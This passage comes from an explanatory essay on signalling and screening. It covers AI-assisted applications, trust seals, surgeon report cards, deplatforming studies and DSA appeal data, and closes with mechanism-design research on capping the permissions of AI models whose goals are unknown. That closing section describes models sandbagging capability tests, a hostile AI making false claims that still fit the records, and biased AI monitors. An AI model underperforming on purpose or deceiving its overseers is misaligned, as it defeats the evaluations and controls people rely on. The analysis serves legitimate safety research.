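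*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern on Upwork, another large freelance site. After the release of ChatGPT, the skills and experience in workers' profiles predicted client demand less well in the jobs most exposed to AI, while price predicted it better. Galdin and Silbert's simulation also predicts more competition on price, but the Upwork result could partly reflect AI making workers' skills matter less for the work itself.

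### When AI makes a signal more accurate

AI can make written signals more informative, and Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) worked out when in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, a boost from AI, and random noise. The reader sees only the total and tries to infer the expertise. Whether AI makes that easier or harder depends on whether it helps experts more than other people.

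They illustrate this with a case where expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the pitch explains half of the variation in expertise. With AI, the share it explains is

(1 + c)² / (4 + 2c)

where c is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if AI helps experts more. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, c is 0 and the share falls to a quarter, because the boost is just more noise. If c is 1, the share rises to two thirds. The break-even value is about 0.62, so AI has to favour experts quite strongly before readers learn more from the pitch than they did without it.

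Cowgill and colleagues tested which case applies in practice. They asked 343 people to write cover letters or business pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged whether the writers were experts, knowing which texts had involved ChatGPT. The judges made 4 to 9 per cent more errors when the writers had access to ChatGPT, and they became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. On average, AI helped non-experts slightly more than experts.

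Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, AI helped experts more and made the judgments more accurate, possibly because experts know the English terms in their field and so can direct the program and correct its mistakes. The experiment took place in 2023, and later models may need less correction, which would make this advantage smaller.

Field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most. The better letters did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight to.

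### When AI makes the truth more expensive

A signal can also become more wasteful while staying fully accurate. In Spence's example, a unit of education cost able workers 0.5 and would have cost less able workers 1, which was as much as they could gain by imitating the able. Suppose the signal is instead the quality of a written application, and AI reduces the cost per unit to 0.4 for able applicants and 0.5 for less able ones. One unit no longer deters imitators, because it costs them only half of what they would gain. Able applicants now have to produce two units, at a cost of 0.8. The employer can still tell who is able, exactly as before, but each able applicant spends 0.3 more.

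*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that this can happen in a market where AI companies choose their own prices and products. In the example, the waste rises only because AI narrows the gap between the two groups.

Competition between AI companies can make this worse. If several companies offer the same tool, its price falls to the cost of running it, imitation becomes cheaper, and able applicants have to produce more to stand out. Vaccari finds that a monopoly that charges more can lead to the same information with less effort and computing power.

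Employers could respond with tests that AI can't easily help with, such as a supervised work trial, but even this can backfire in Vaccari's model. In one example, 95 of every 100 applicants are able, and without trials they buy AI help and prove their ability with written work. Then a rule makes employers offer trials, at 90 per cent of the length at which trials alone would separate able applicants from the rest. Able applicants now need much less written work, so the AI company earns more by helping less able applicants keep up. It changes its product and price to do this, both groups submit the same evidence, and employers can no longer tell them apart. Trials long enough to separate the groups by themselves would avoid this. These examples are theoretical, and nobody has yet shown how common such cases are.

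### A trust seal that attracted worse websites

A quality seal can mislead people because bad actors have more to gain from it. In the 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for certification and display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 per cent of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others, according to Edelman's summary of the research, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The trustworthiness ratings came from SiteAdvisor, an automated website-testing service, and Edelman was on its advisory board.

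An online shop that everyone already trusts gains little from a seal, while a doubtful one may gain many customers. If both pay the same fee and the checks are light, the doubtful shop has more reason to apply. In Spence's model, education is easier for more able workers to get, but such a seal is no easier for trustworthy shops to get, so it attracts the shops it should keep out. Edelman (2006) also pointed out that certifiers earned money for each seal they issued and nothing for refusing one, which gave them little reason to be strict.

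TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to get a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides' figures could be correct. If every applicant that failed was untrustworthy, then about 17 per cent of all applicants were untrustworthy, and TRUSTe reduced this to 5.4 per cent among certified sites. That lower rate was still more than twice the rate among sites that never applied. The seal could therefore have improved the sites that obtained it and still misled customers who took it as a sign of above-average safety.

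TRUSTe's standards covered privacy and the use of personal data, while Edelman's data measured the general safety of websites. A site can follow its privacy policy and still be unsafe, but a visitor who sees a "trust" seal may not know that the certifier checked only the policy.

### Report cards that made some patients unwelcome

Even a rating built from true results can do harm if the people it rates can choose which cases to take. In December 1990, New York began publishing death rates for each hospital that performed heart bypass surgery, and later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can usually see more about a patient than the adjustment accounts for. They can therefore improve their scores by turning away patients who look sicker than the records suggest.

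*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients. Weaker surgeons can hide their weakness by treating mainly healthy patients, with whom they get nearly the same results as good surgeons. And a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals help it much less.

Surgeons' published death rate can fall even as more patients die. Suppose 1,000 patients need surgery. Eight hundred are fairly healthy and have a 2 per cent chance of dying, and 200 are very ill and have a 10 per cent chance with surgery or 20 per cent without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 patients die and the published rate is 3.6 per cent. If they turn away 100 of the very ill, 26 of the 900 they operate on die, and the published rate falls to 2.9 per cent. But 20 of the 100 they turned away also die, so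 total deaths rise to 46.

Several early studies found that bypass deaths in New York fell sharply after the report cards appeared. Dranove and colleagues objected that those studies counted only patients who had the operation. They instead studied all elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, comparing New York and Pennsylvania with other states. A heart attack is an emergency, so report cards should have little effect on who is in this group.

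Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals. Surgeons performed more bypasses in total but shifted them from sicker patients to healthier ones, who had less to gain. Severely ill patients received less effective treatments that the cards didn't cover. Costs rose and sicker patients did worse, so the researchers concluded that the cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

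Surgeons have reported this behaviour in surveys. In one cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. In another, described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky operation whose results the state didn't publish.

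The evidence that more patients died is weaker. Dranove and colleagues found a rise in average mortality, but *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes it as statistically marginal. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, questioned whether surgeons had avoided sick patients. They studied a short period in Pennsylvania when surgeons already had a reason to improve their scores but patients couldn't yet see the report cards. Either choosing healthier patients or operating better would have reduced the death rate among bypass patients, but it fell by only 0.05 percentage points, so Chen and Meinecke concluded that surgeons had done neither.

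This is good evidence that surgeons did little before the public could see their results, but they may have become more cautious afterwards. It also doesn't explain why so many surgeons said that they avoided risky patients. Some very ill patients probably found it harder to get surgery, but how many died as a result is uncertain.

Any benefit also depends on people using the ratings. According to *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, which examines public reporting of heart surgery in England, patients generally don't use such data to make decisions. If patients ignore the ratings but surgeons worry about them, publication can make surgeons more cautious without helping patients choose a better surgeon.

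## Does removing bad accounts from online platforms reduce harm overall?

The surgeons' report cards counted only patients who had an operation, so they missed anyone who died after a surgeon turned them away. An online platform's statistics have a similar gap because they leave out what the owners of banned accounts do on other sites. A ban can therefore improve the platform without reducing total harm. It helps to ask separately whether the platform banned the right accounts, whether the platform improved, and whether harm fell once other sites are included.

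### Reddit's bans of 2015

The best-known evidence on the second question comes from Reddit, a discussion site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. In 2015, Reddit banned several subreddits for harassment. One was r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers and was used to ridicule photos of overweight people. Another was a smaller forum devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the bans reduced hate speech on Reddit or just moved it to other forums.

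The researchers matched each of 22,211 users of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 users of the racist forum with someone who had posted in neither and whose account was similar in age, activity and popularity. They drew these matches from other forums that users of the banned forums also visited. To measure hate speech, they listed words that were unusually common in the banned forums, then removed those with innocent uses by hand.

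After the ban, 21 per cent of r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 per cent of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. Users who stayed were about as active as their matches, but they used far fewer hate words than before. The gap in hate-word use between them and their matches shrank by 91 per cent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 per cent for the racist forum. With the longer, unfiltered word list, it shrank by 82 and 59 per cent.

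Some of this fall was inevitable, because the forums where people had used these words no longer existed. Their behavior elsewhere on Reddit is more informative. The researchers examined more than 1,400 forums where users from the banned ones had at least doubled their activity, and found no significant change in hate speech among either the new arrivals or the existing members. Some users created replacement forums, but these died out within weeks or Reddit banned them too.

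So Reddit did improve, at least by this measure, which doesn't count abuse that uses other words. Chandrasekharan and colleagues warned that the behaviour might have moved to other sites. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* offers some evidence on this for r/fatpeoplehate. It tracks that forum's members, and those of a conspiracy forum, to a rival site called Voat, where both the most active and the less active members generally posted less than they had on Reddit.

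Reddit's choice of targets also limits what we can learn from the results about ordinary bans. According to *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021), most research on Reddit bans covers only one or two forums, often chosen because they were notorious.

### Communities that moved to their own websites

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that moved from Reddit to other websites. The first, r/The_Donald, was a forum for Donald Trump supporters that was also known for harassment and conspiracy theories. Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020. The second, r/Incels, was a forum for men who blamed their looks for their loneliness. Reddit banned it in November 2017. Leaders of both communities set up the new websites and encouraged members to join.

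The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted a trend line to each period and measured the jump between the two lines. The table gives each jump as a percentage of the average before the move.

| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Share of posts rated toxic | +42% | No clear change |

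The last row covers only posts that mention the groups the community targeted most, such as Democrats or women. Far fewer newcomers joined either community after it left Reddit.

Posts per user rose because the most committed members were the ones who moved. The researchers identified 8,651 members of r/The_Donald who used the same name on both sites, and these people typically posted only a little over half as much as before. But the toxic share of their posts rose by about 32 per cent, so the increase in toxicity wasn't only due to which members had moved.

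Whether harm fell depends on how one weighs fewer posts against more hostile ones. r/The_Donald was left with 45 per cent of its posts, and the share that were toxic was 1.42 times as high. If harm is proportional to the number of toxic posts, about 64 per cent of it remained, which would be an improvement. But if a small, hostile group is more likely to organise harassment or violence, harm could rise even with fewer posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that nobody knows whether halving a community's posts is worth it if each user becomes 10 per cent more toxic.

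### How much displacement cancels the gain?

In the base example, a perfect test costing 3 per honest agent raises the market's value from 4,500 to 6,650 if the 50 dishonest agents do no harm after buyers refuse them. If they continue to do some harm elsewhere, the total is lower.

| Share of harm that continues elsewhere | Harm elsewhere | Total, counting harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,650 |
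| 20% | 1,000 | 5,650 |
| 43% | 2,150 | 4,500 |
| 75% | 3,750 | 2,900 |
| All of it | 5,000 | 1,650 |

Sorting is no longer worthwhile overall once excluded agents do more than 43 per cent of their former harm elsewhere. The people running the market would still see a value of 6,650 in every row, because the victims elsewhere are not their customers, and they could honestly report that the test had eliminated fraud in their market.

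The limit depends on the cost of the test:

**Break-even displacement = 1 − cost of tests / harm from dishonest agents**

In this example, the limit is 1 − 2,850/5,000, or 43 per cent. If the test cost 1 per honest agent, the limit would be 81 per cent. If it cost nothing, any reduction in harm would be a gain.

Displacement depends on how many of the excluded actors continue and how much harm each then does. If 30 of the 50 dishonest agents give up and the other 20 each do 10 per cent more harm than before, 44 per cent of the harm continues, which is just over the limit.

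The 64 per cent estimate for r/The_Donald is also over 43 per cent, but that doesn't make the ban a mistake. Anybody could read the forum, so Reddit didn't have to test its other users to find it. The ban therefore placed almost no burden on honest users, and the limit was close to 100 per cent. The 43 per cent limit is more relevant when a platform has to check everyone to find a few offenders, as with CAPTCHAs or identity checks.

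### When Parler went offline

Studies that count posts on one new site miss harm that spreads to other sites, and they miss people who read harmful posts without writing any. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using data from Americans whom the Nielsen Company pays to let it track their computers or phones.

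Parler was a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, with about 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. The researchers compared 344 people who had used Parler in December with similar people who had used other fringe sites but hardly visited Parler.

On computers, the shutdown reduced Parler users' chance of visiting Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points, but raised their chance of visiting another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, by 10.9 points. On phones, the chance of visiting Parler fell by 17.6 points and the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 15.9. Activity across all fringe sites combined, including Parler, did not change significantly.

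If daily visits were a good measure of harm, nearly all of the harm would have moved to other sites, and even a free test would have gained almost nothing. But visits are a crude measure, since the same person may see worse or milder material on a different site. The groups were also small and the estimates imprecise. The rise on computers could have been anywhere from about 6 to 16 points, so a modest fall in total activity is still possible. The study also took place during exceptional political unrest.

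The Parler results differ from the Reddit results partly because of how they were measured, and plausibly also because the users' situations differed. People who left Reddit lost a popular site where strangers could easily come across their posts, while Parler's users were already on a fringe site and could easily join others like it.

### What happened to the people who stayed on Twitter

Twitter also removed accounts after the attack on the Capitol, suspending Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts on 8 January 2021. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a survey around the 2020 election. The study estimated each account's political position from the news sites the account linked to, and compared the results with those of similar accounts on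 Reddit.

The remaining Twitter users at first moved further from the political centre, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*, but they drifted back over the following year. The matched Reddit users showed neither change, which suggests that something specific to Twitter caused both. A study that stopped after a month might have concluded that the bans had backfired.

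However, conservative users were less likely to remain active on Twitter, and Buntain and Snegovaya say it is unclear how much this disengagement explains their results. A move towards the political centre also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Buntain and Snegovaya cite more direct evidence from McCabe and colleagues, who found that followers of the banned accounts tended to share less misinformation afterwards.

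Harm can also move from one account to another on the same platform. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in October 2025, examines a period when Twitter was removing accounts under a "five strikes" rule. Right-wing commentators who were still on the site accounted for a larger share of the content, and their tweets spread 88 per cent more than before. Other events may have contributed, but this fits the idea that an audience that loses one source will look for another.

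### Where removal is most likely to help

The evidence favours removal most clearly when bad actors depend on a large platform to find their audience or victims. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measures attention to banned influencers across the internet, not just on the platform that banned them, and finds that it fell. This is better evidence about the third question than a fall in posts on one site, though attention is only a rough guide to harm.

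Some banned users become more active elsewhere. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compares users of Gettr, a fringe network, whom Twitter had banned with similar users who could still post on both sites. The banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay there. But toxicity on Gettr did not rise substantially over time, and the users who could post on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents. Moving such people to a site where they mostly meet supporters may spare their targets some abuse, even if it does nothing to moderate their views.

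Earlier research found that users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab, so Gettr may not be typical.

Removing a community early should also help. A ban stops most new people from joining, so the group that moves elsewhere is smaller if the platform acts before the community has grown. This argument comes from the study of r/The_Donald and r/Incels, and it holds only if the platform can tell early which communities will become harmful. A platform that bans sooner, on weaker evidence, will make more mistakes.

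Platforms can also tighten their rules instead of removing users. After Parler returned with stricter rules, its existing users became significantly less toxic and shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, according to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023). But they also shared more links to questionable sources, and some users still moved to other fringe sites.

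Displacement could be worse for AI agents than it was for these communities, because an agent that cheats strangers doesn't have to persuade an audience to follow it to a new site, as an influencer does. Its operator may only have to register it again under another name.

### How often platforms remove the wrong things

The bans in these studies targeted well-known users and communities, so it was fairly clear whom the platform was removing. That is much harder to tell in most moderation, which consists of millions of routine decisions about obscure accounts and posts.

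The best official data come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions, handle complaints and publish figures. Users whose complaints fail can go to an independent out-of-court body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for the law's first two years. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives more recent figures from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies.

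| Who reviewed the decisions | Period | Number reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Largest platforms | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Out-of-court bodies | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Out-of-court bodies | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025–September 2026 | Cases where it could see the content | 74% |

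People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so it would be wrong to conclude that between 30 and 85 per cent of all removals are mistakes. For example, TikTok reversed 46 per cent of the decisions that users complained about, but according to Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, later checks confirmed that 97.6 per cent of its automated removals were correct.

Both figures can be true. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2.4 per cent of the removals, or 24,000, are wrong. If users appeal half of the wrong removals and 14,000 of the correct ones, the platform will receive 26,000 appeals and should reverse 12,000 of them, or 46 per cent. The other 12,000 mistakes will not appear in the appeal figures.

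A low error rate can still affect many people. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. If 2.4 per cent of those automated removals were wrong, TikTok made about 2.3 million mistakes in six months. The 2.4 per cent error rate is based on TikTok's own figures, and it measures how well the company applied its rules. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law, so a "correct" removal may have prevented serious harm or very little.

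The out-of-court figures are even harder to interpret. They include complaints about harmful content that a platform left up, so an overturned decision isn't always a wrongful removal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) also describes a large number of default decisions, which users won on procedural grounds because the platform didn't supply the content. These may explain part of the 85 per cent. The 74 per cent figure is more informative because it covers only cases where reviewers saw the content, but few users take a dispute to an outside body. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms decided about 3,000 internal complaints for every dispute that went to one.

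Reversal rates also vary widely between companies. In Maynard's tally, YouTube reversed 9.6 per cent of the decisions it reviewed, and the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent. These rates probably depend as much on who complains and what each company counts as a complaint as on how accurate the original decisions were. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes.

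### What appeals leave out

People may not appeal because they don't know how, don't expect to win, or have already opened another account. Others can't appeal because platforms have suspended them for making "manifestly unfounded" complaints. This happened about 1.65 million times in the same half-year, almost always on YouTube. Many of those complaints may have been unfounded, but if the suspensions also discourage people with good cases from appealing, the appeal figures won't include those cases.

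Appeals work especially badly for banned accounts, where a mistake harms the user most. Appeals Centre Europe says that people who lose an account often can't get a meaningful review on any platform, although Meta has improved somewhat. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in a year and received two. Its rulings are not binding, and it often can't tell whether platforms follow them. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, December 2026) reported that Meta had promised to make it easier to report content on Facebook and Instagram, but that the problem of unjustified account bans remained unsolved.

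Reinstating an account also doesn't undo the whole loss. A shop that gets its account back after two months has still lost two months of sales, and its customers may have gone elsewhere. That lost trade counts here as a cost of wrongful exclusion, even though the official figures record the case as corrected.

The EU's public database of moderation decisions can't fill these gaps. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed 630 million records that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, and found problems with the quality of every platform's data. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, then typically reported decisions a month after making them. More importantly, the records describe each decision but don't identify the post or user. Even if platforms complied perfectly with the present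 format, researchers couldn't check whether a removal was justified or follow a banned user to another site, so the first and third questions would remain open.

### A badge that anyone could buy

Platforms can also mark the accounts they consider genuine, which avoids banning anyone but requires users to know what the mark means. Twitter used to give a blue check mark to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. In November 2022 it began selling the mark to subscribers, and it continued to do so after becoming X in 2023.

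On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty for breaking the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the three breaches the Commission found. Two concerned access to data and X's record of advertisements. The third was that the check mark deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation. The Commission objected that anyone could pay for "verified" status "without the company meaningfully verifying who is behind the account" (quoted in PPC Land, *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*).

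Charging for a badge is, by itself, a poor way to separate honest accounts from impostors. Suppose a badge costs $8 a month and is worth $5 to an ordinary user and $200 to a fraudster posing as a bank. Only the fraudster buys it. Raising the price makes this worse because honest buyers leave first. The website trust seals described earlier had the same weakness.

An identity check can reverse this. If showing a passport takes an honest user time and trouble worth 2, while a fraudster would have to spend 300 on convincing false documents, a badge with a fee of 1 is worth getting for the honest user but not for the fraudster. The check separates the two because passing it is much harder for the fraudster, as in Spence's model. The fee can then be low, as long as it covers the cost of checking.

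Having to pay for each account helps against cheap mass spam because, like a tedious sign-up form, it deters people who want thousands of accounts. It does little to stop a fraudster who needs only one convincing account.

The badge does most harm when users don't know that it shows only that someone has paid. If they all knew, it would deceive nobody. According to UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator, the DSA doesn't require platforms to verify their users but forbids them to suggest falsely that they have. In principle, a platform could therefore stop the deception either by checking identities or by calling the badge a subscription mark. Renaming it would be much cheaper, but users would still have no way to tell a real bank from an impostor.

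## Does telling aligned AI models from misaligned ones improve results?

A company that distrusts an AI model can restrict what it does, whereas a platform that distrusts an account usually has to either keep it or remove it. For example, the company can let the model read files but not delete them, or spend money only up to a limit. If restrictions like these prevent most of the harm a misaligned model could do, it matters less which models are misaligned.

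In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) work out how much it matters, in a simple setting, to tell aligned AI models from misaligned ones. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. Here the rule-maker doesn't know an AI model's abilities or goals.

### Limiting a model without knowing its aims

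Suppose a company uses an AI model to buy supplies. The right amount to spend on an order varies evenly between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars. The model can see the right amount and the company can't, but the model aims to overspend by a fixed amount b, called its *bias*. The company's loss on each order is the square of the difference between what the model spends and the right amount. (The supplies are only an illustration. Bergemann and colleagues describe the problem abstractly and mention spending, tool use and authorisation as things one could limit.)

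If the model can spend freely, the company loses b² on every order. Without the model, the company does best by spending 0.5 each time, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. A model with a bias above about 0.29 is therefore worse than no model, unless the company limits its spending.

A *permission cap* is an upper limit on what an AI system may do, which in this case is the most it can spend on one order. If the company knows the bias and it is below one half, the best cap is 1 − b. The model then reaches the cap whenever the right amount is above 1 − 2b. For those orders it spends 1 − b, which is the middle of the range from 1 − 2b to 1 and so the best single amount for all of them. On the other orders it overspends by b as before. Spending the middle of a range 2b wide gives an average squared error of b²/3, so the company's loss is

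(1 − 2b) · b² + 2b · b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

A more biased model should have a tighter cap. But a looser cap would serve the model's goals better, so the company can't expect it to reveal its bias.

### When tests of ability help

AI laboratories already decide how widely to release a model partly by testing what it can do. Bergemann and colleagues quote such policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A low score on these tests is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high one, because a model can score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, but can't pass a test that is beyond it.

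A company can give a looser cap to models with high scores. If it gives the looser cap to models with low scores instead, more capable models can get it by underperforming. So caps must either rise with tested ability or stay the same.

Whether this is a problem depends on how bias varies with ability. Suppose two models are equally common. One can't spend more than 0.8 on an order even without a cap, and the other can spend any amount. One of the two has a bias of 0.1 and the other has 0.3.

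| | Ideal limit for the less able model | Ideal limit for the abler model | Best the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler model is less biased | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Abler model is more biased | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.776 for both |

In the first row, the more capable model passes a hard test and gets the looser cap. The less capable model would also benefit from that cap but can't pass the test. The company does as well as if it knew everything about both models, even though it tested only their capability.

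In the second row, the company would like to cap the more capable model at 0.7 and leave the other at its natural limit of 0.8. The more capable model would then fail the test on purpose to get 0.8. The company therefore does best by giving both models the same cap, which doesn't require a test. Making the test harder or more precise wouldn't help, because the more capable model gains by failing it.

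In Proposition 3, Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. Evaluation achieves as much as full knowledge if bias falls as ability rises, but adds nothing to a common cap if bias rises with ability. If moderately able models are the most biased, the company should give a middle group one shared cap and relax it for the most able models, which can prove their ability and so show that they are less biased.

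### Why asking the model doesn't help

Models may also have the same abilities and differ only in bias. The company could let each model choose from a menu of permissions, much as insurers separate buyers by offering several policies, but if different models chose different spending caps, the most biased would end up with the loosest. This is because every biased model would benefit from room to overspend, and the more biased ones would benefit most.

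Proposition 4 shows that a single cap does at least as well as any menu that relies on the model's own report. The proof replaces each option on the menu with a cap that the model would find equally good, which never makes the company worse off. These caps can only stay level or rise with bias, while the company wants them to fall. Moving every model to one cap in between is therefore at least as good for the company. That cap is

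**Best common cap = 1 − √(average of b²)**

The result requires the cap to be at least as high as the largest possible bias, which rules out extreme misalignment.

Suppose biases of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely. The average squared bias is 0.05, so the best common cap is 0.776. The table applies the paper's formulas to these illustrative numbers, which are not estimates for any real model.

| | Loss with bias 0.1 | Loss with bias 0.3 | Expected loss |
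|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| No cap | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.0500 |
| One cap at 0.776 | 0.0108 | 0.0556 | 0.0332 |
| Bias observed, caps at 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.0087 | 0.0540 | 0.0313 |

The common cap lowers the expected loss by 0.0168 without distinguishing the models. That is about 90 per cent of the 0.0187 reduction that knowing each model's bias would bring. Perfect identification would lower the loss by at most another 0.0019, so a test that cost more than that per order would leave the company worse off.

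A realistic test would help less. If it identified the bias correctly nine times in ten, and the company set the best cap after each result, the expected loss would be 0.0320, only 0.0012 lower than without the test.

The company might instead use another AI to observe the model's bias and set its cap. But that monitor may also be biased, and would then set caps that serve its own goals. With a monitor biased toward overspending by 0.05, the expected loss is 0.0330, which removes nearly all the benefit of knowing the biases. If the monitor's bias is above about 0.054, the company would do better with the common cap.

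Improving the models would help far more. If better training halved both biases, the expected loss under the best common cap would fall from 0.0332 to 0.0104. This reduction is about 12 times as large as the one the company could get by identifying which model is which.

### When knowing the bias would be worth more

The value of identification also depends on what the company can do with the knowledge. So far it could only set limits. Suppose it could also change the model's rewards, as developers do in training. A penalty of 2b per unit spent cancels a bias of b, so a model with a bias of 0.3 will choose exactly the right amount if it loses 0.6 of reward for each unit. Knowing the bias would then let the company remove the whole remaining loss of 0.0332 instead of 0.0019 of it. The same information is worth about 18 times as much because it allows a better response, which is Hirshleifer's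 condition again.

A model's objective may also be worse than overspending. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI whose objective is either the same as the designer's or its exact opposite. Its example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. The designer gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each patient treated unnecessarily. The AI knows which patient traits predict a need for treatment, and the designer decides which traits to show it.

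The designer can check the AI's claims against past records, but a false claim can still match them. Suppose records show that 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, and a trait splits patients into two groups, one with 40 per cent of them and the other with 60 per cent. In truth, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger one does. A hostile AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller one does. That also comes to 40 per cent of all patients, so it agrees with the records, and the designer treats the larger group and leaves the smaller one untreated.

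Fudenberg and Liang respond by limiting how many patients the AI can affect, much as a permission cap does. Suppose 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer shows the AI only a trait that 1 per cent of all patients have. The designer treats a group only if at least half of its members seem to need it. The AI can't claim that half of the other 99 per cent need treatment without contradicting the records, so it can cause unnecessary treatment for at most 1 per cent of patients. If half of all patients needed treatment, this protection would fail, because the AI could make that claim about either group.

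Limiting the AI's influence reduces its benefits and harms at the same rate. If 25 of 100 patients need treatment, a trait that could single them out can produce a gain of up to 25 if the AI is aligned and a loss of up to 25 if it is hostile. A trait that singles out one patient in 100 can produce a gain or loss of at most 1. Designers who care only about the average result should therefore either trust the AI fully or ignore it. An intermediate restriction suits designers who also need to limit the worst case.

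Identification is worth more here than in the purchasing example. The table uses these best and worst cases for 100 patients.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Best result without knowing | Result if the designer knows | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.5 | 23.75 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If the AI is equally likely to be aligned or hostile, the designer gets no benefit from it without learning which it is. The common cap did well in the purchasing example partly because even the more biased model would still spend more when the company needed more. A hostile AI has no useful tendency like this for a cap to preserve.

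### Rare models that could do enormous damage

In the purchasing example, a cap of 1 also limits the harm from a badly misaligned model, because it can't overspend by more than 1 on any order. Real permissions are often less precise. A model that can change a company's software to repair it can usually also break it, so the only safe limit may remove much of the model's usefulness.

Suppose a model does work worth 100 with full access, or 60 with access so restricted that it can't do serious damage. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would use full access to cause a disaster.

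| Damage from a disaster | Full access | Restricted access | Access based on perfect identification | Value of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.9 | 60 | 99.96 | About 1 |
| 10,000 | 89.9 | 60 | 99.96 | About 10 |
| 1,000,000 | −900.1 | 60 | 99.96 | About 40 |

Identification becomes much more valuable as the possible damage grows, but only up to a point. Once the damage is large enough to justify restricting every model, identification can gain no more than the value lost to those restrictions. If a company could find restrictions that left the model's work worth 95 instead of 60, even perfect identification would be worth only about 5.

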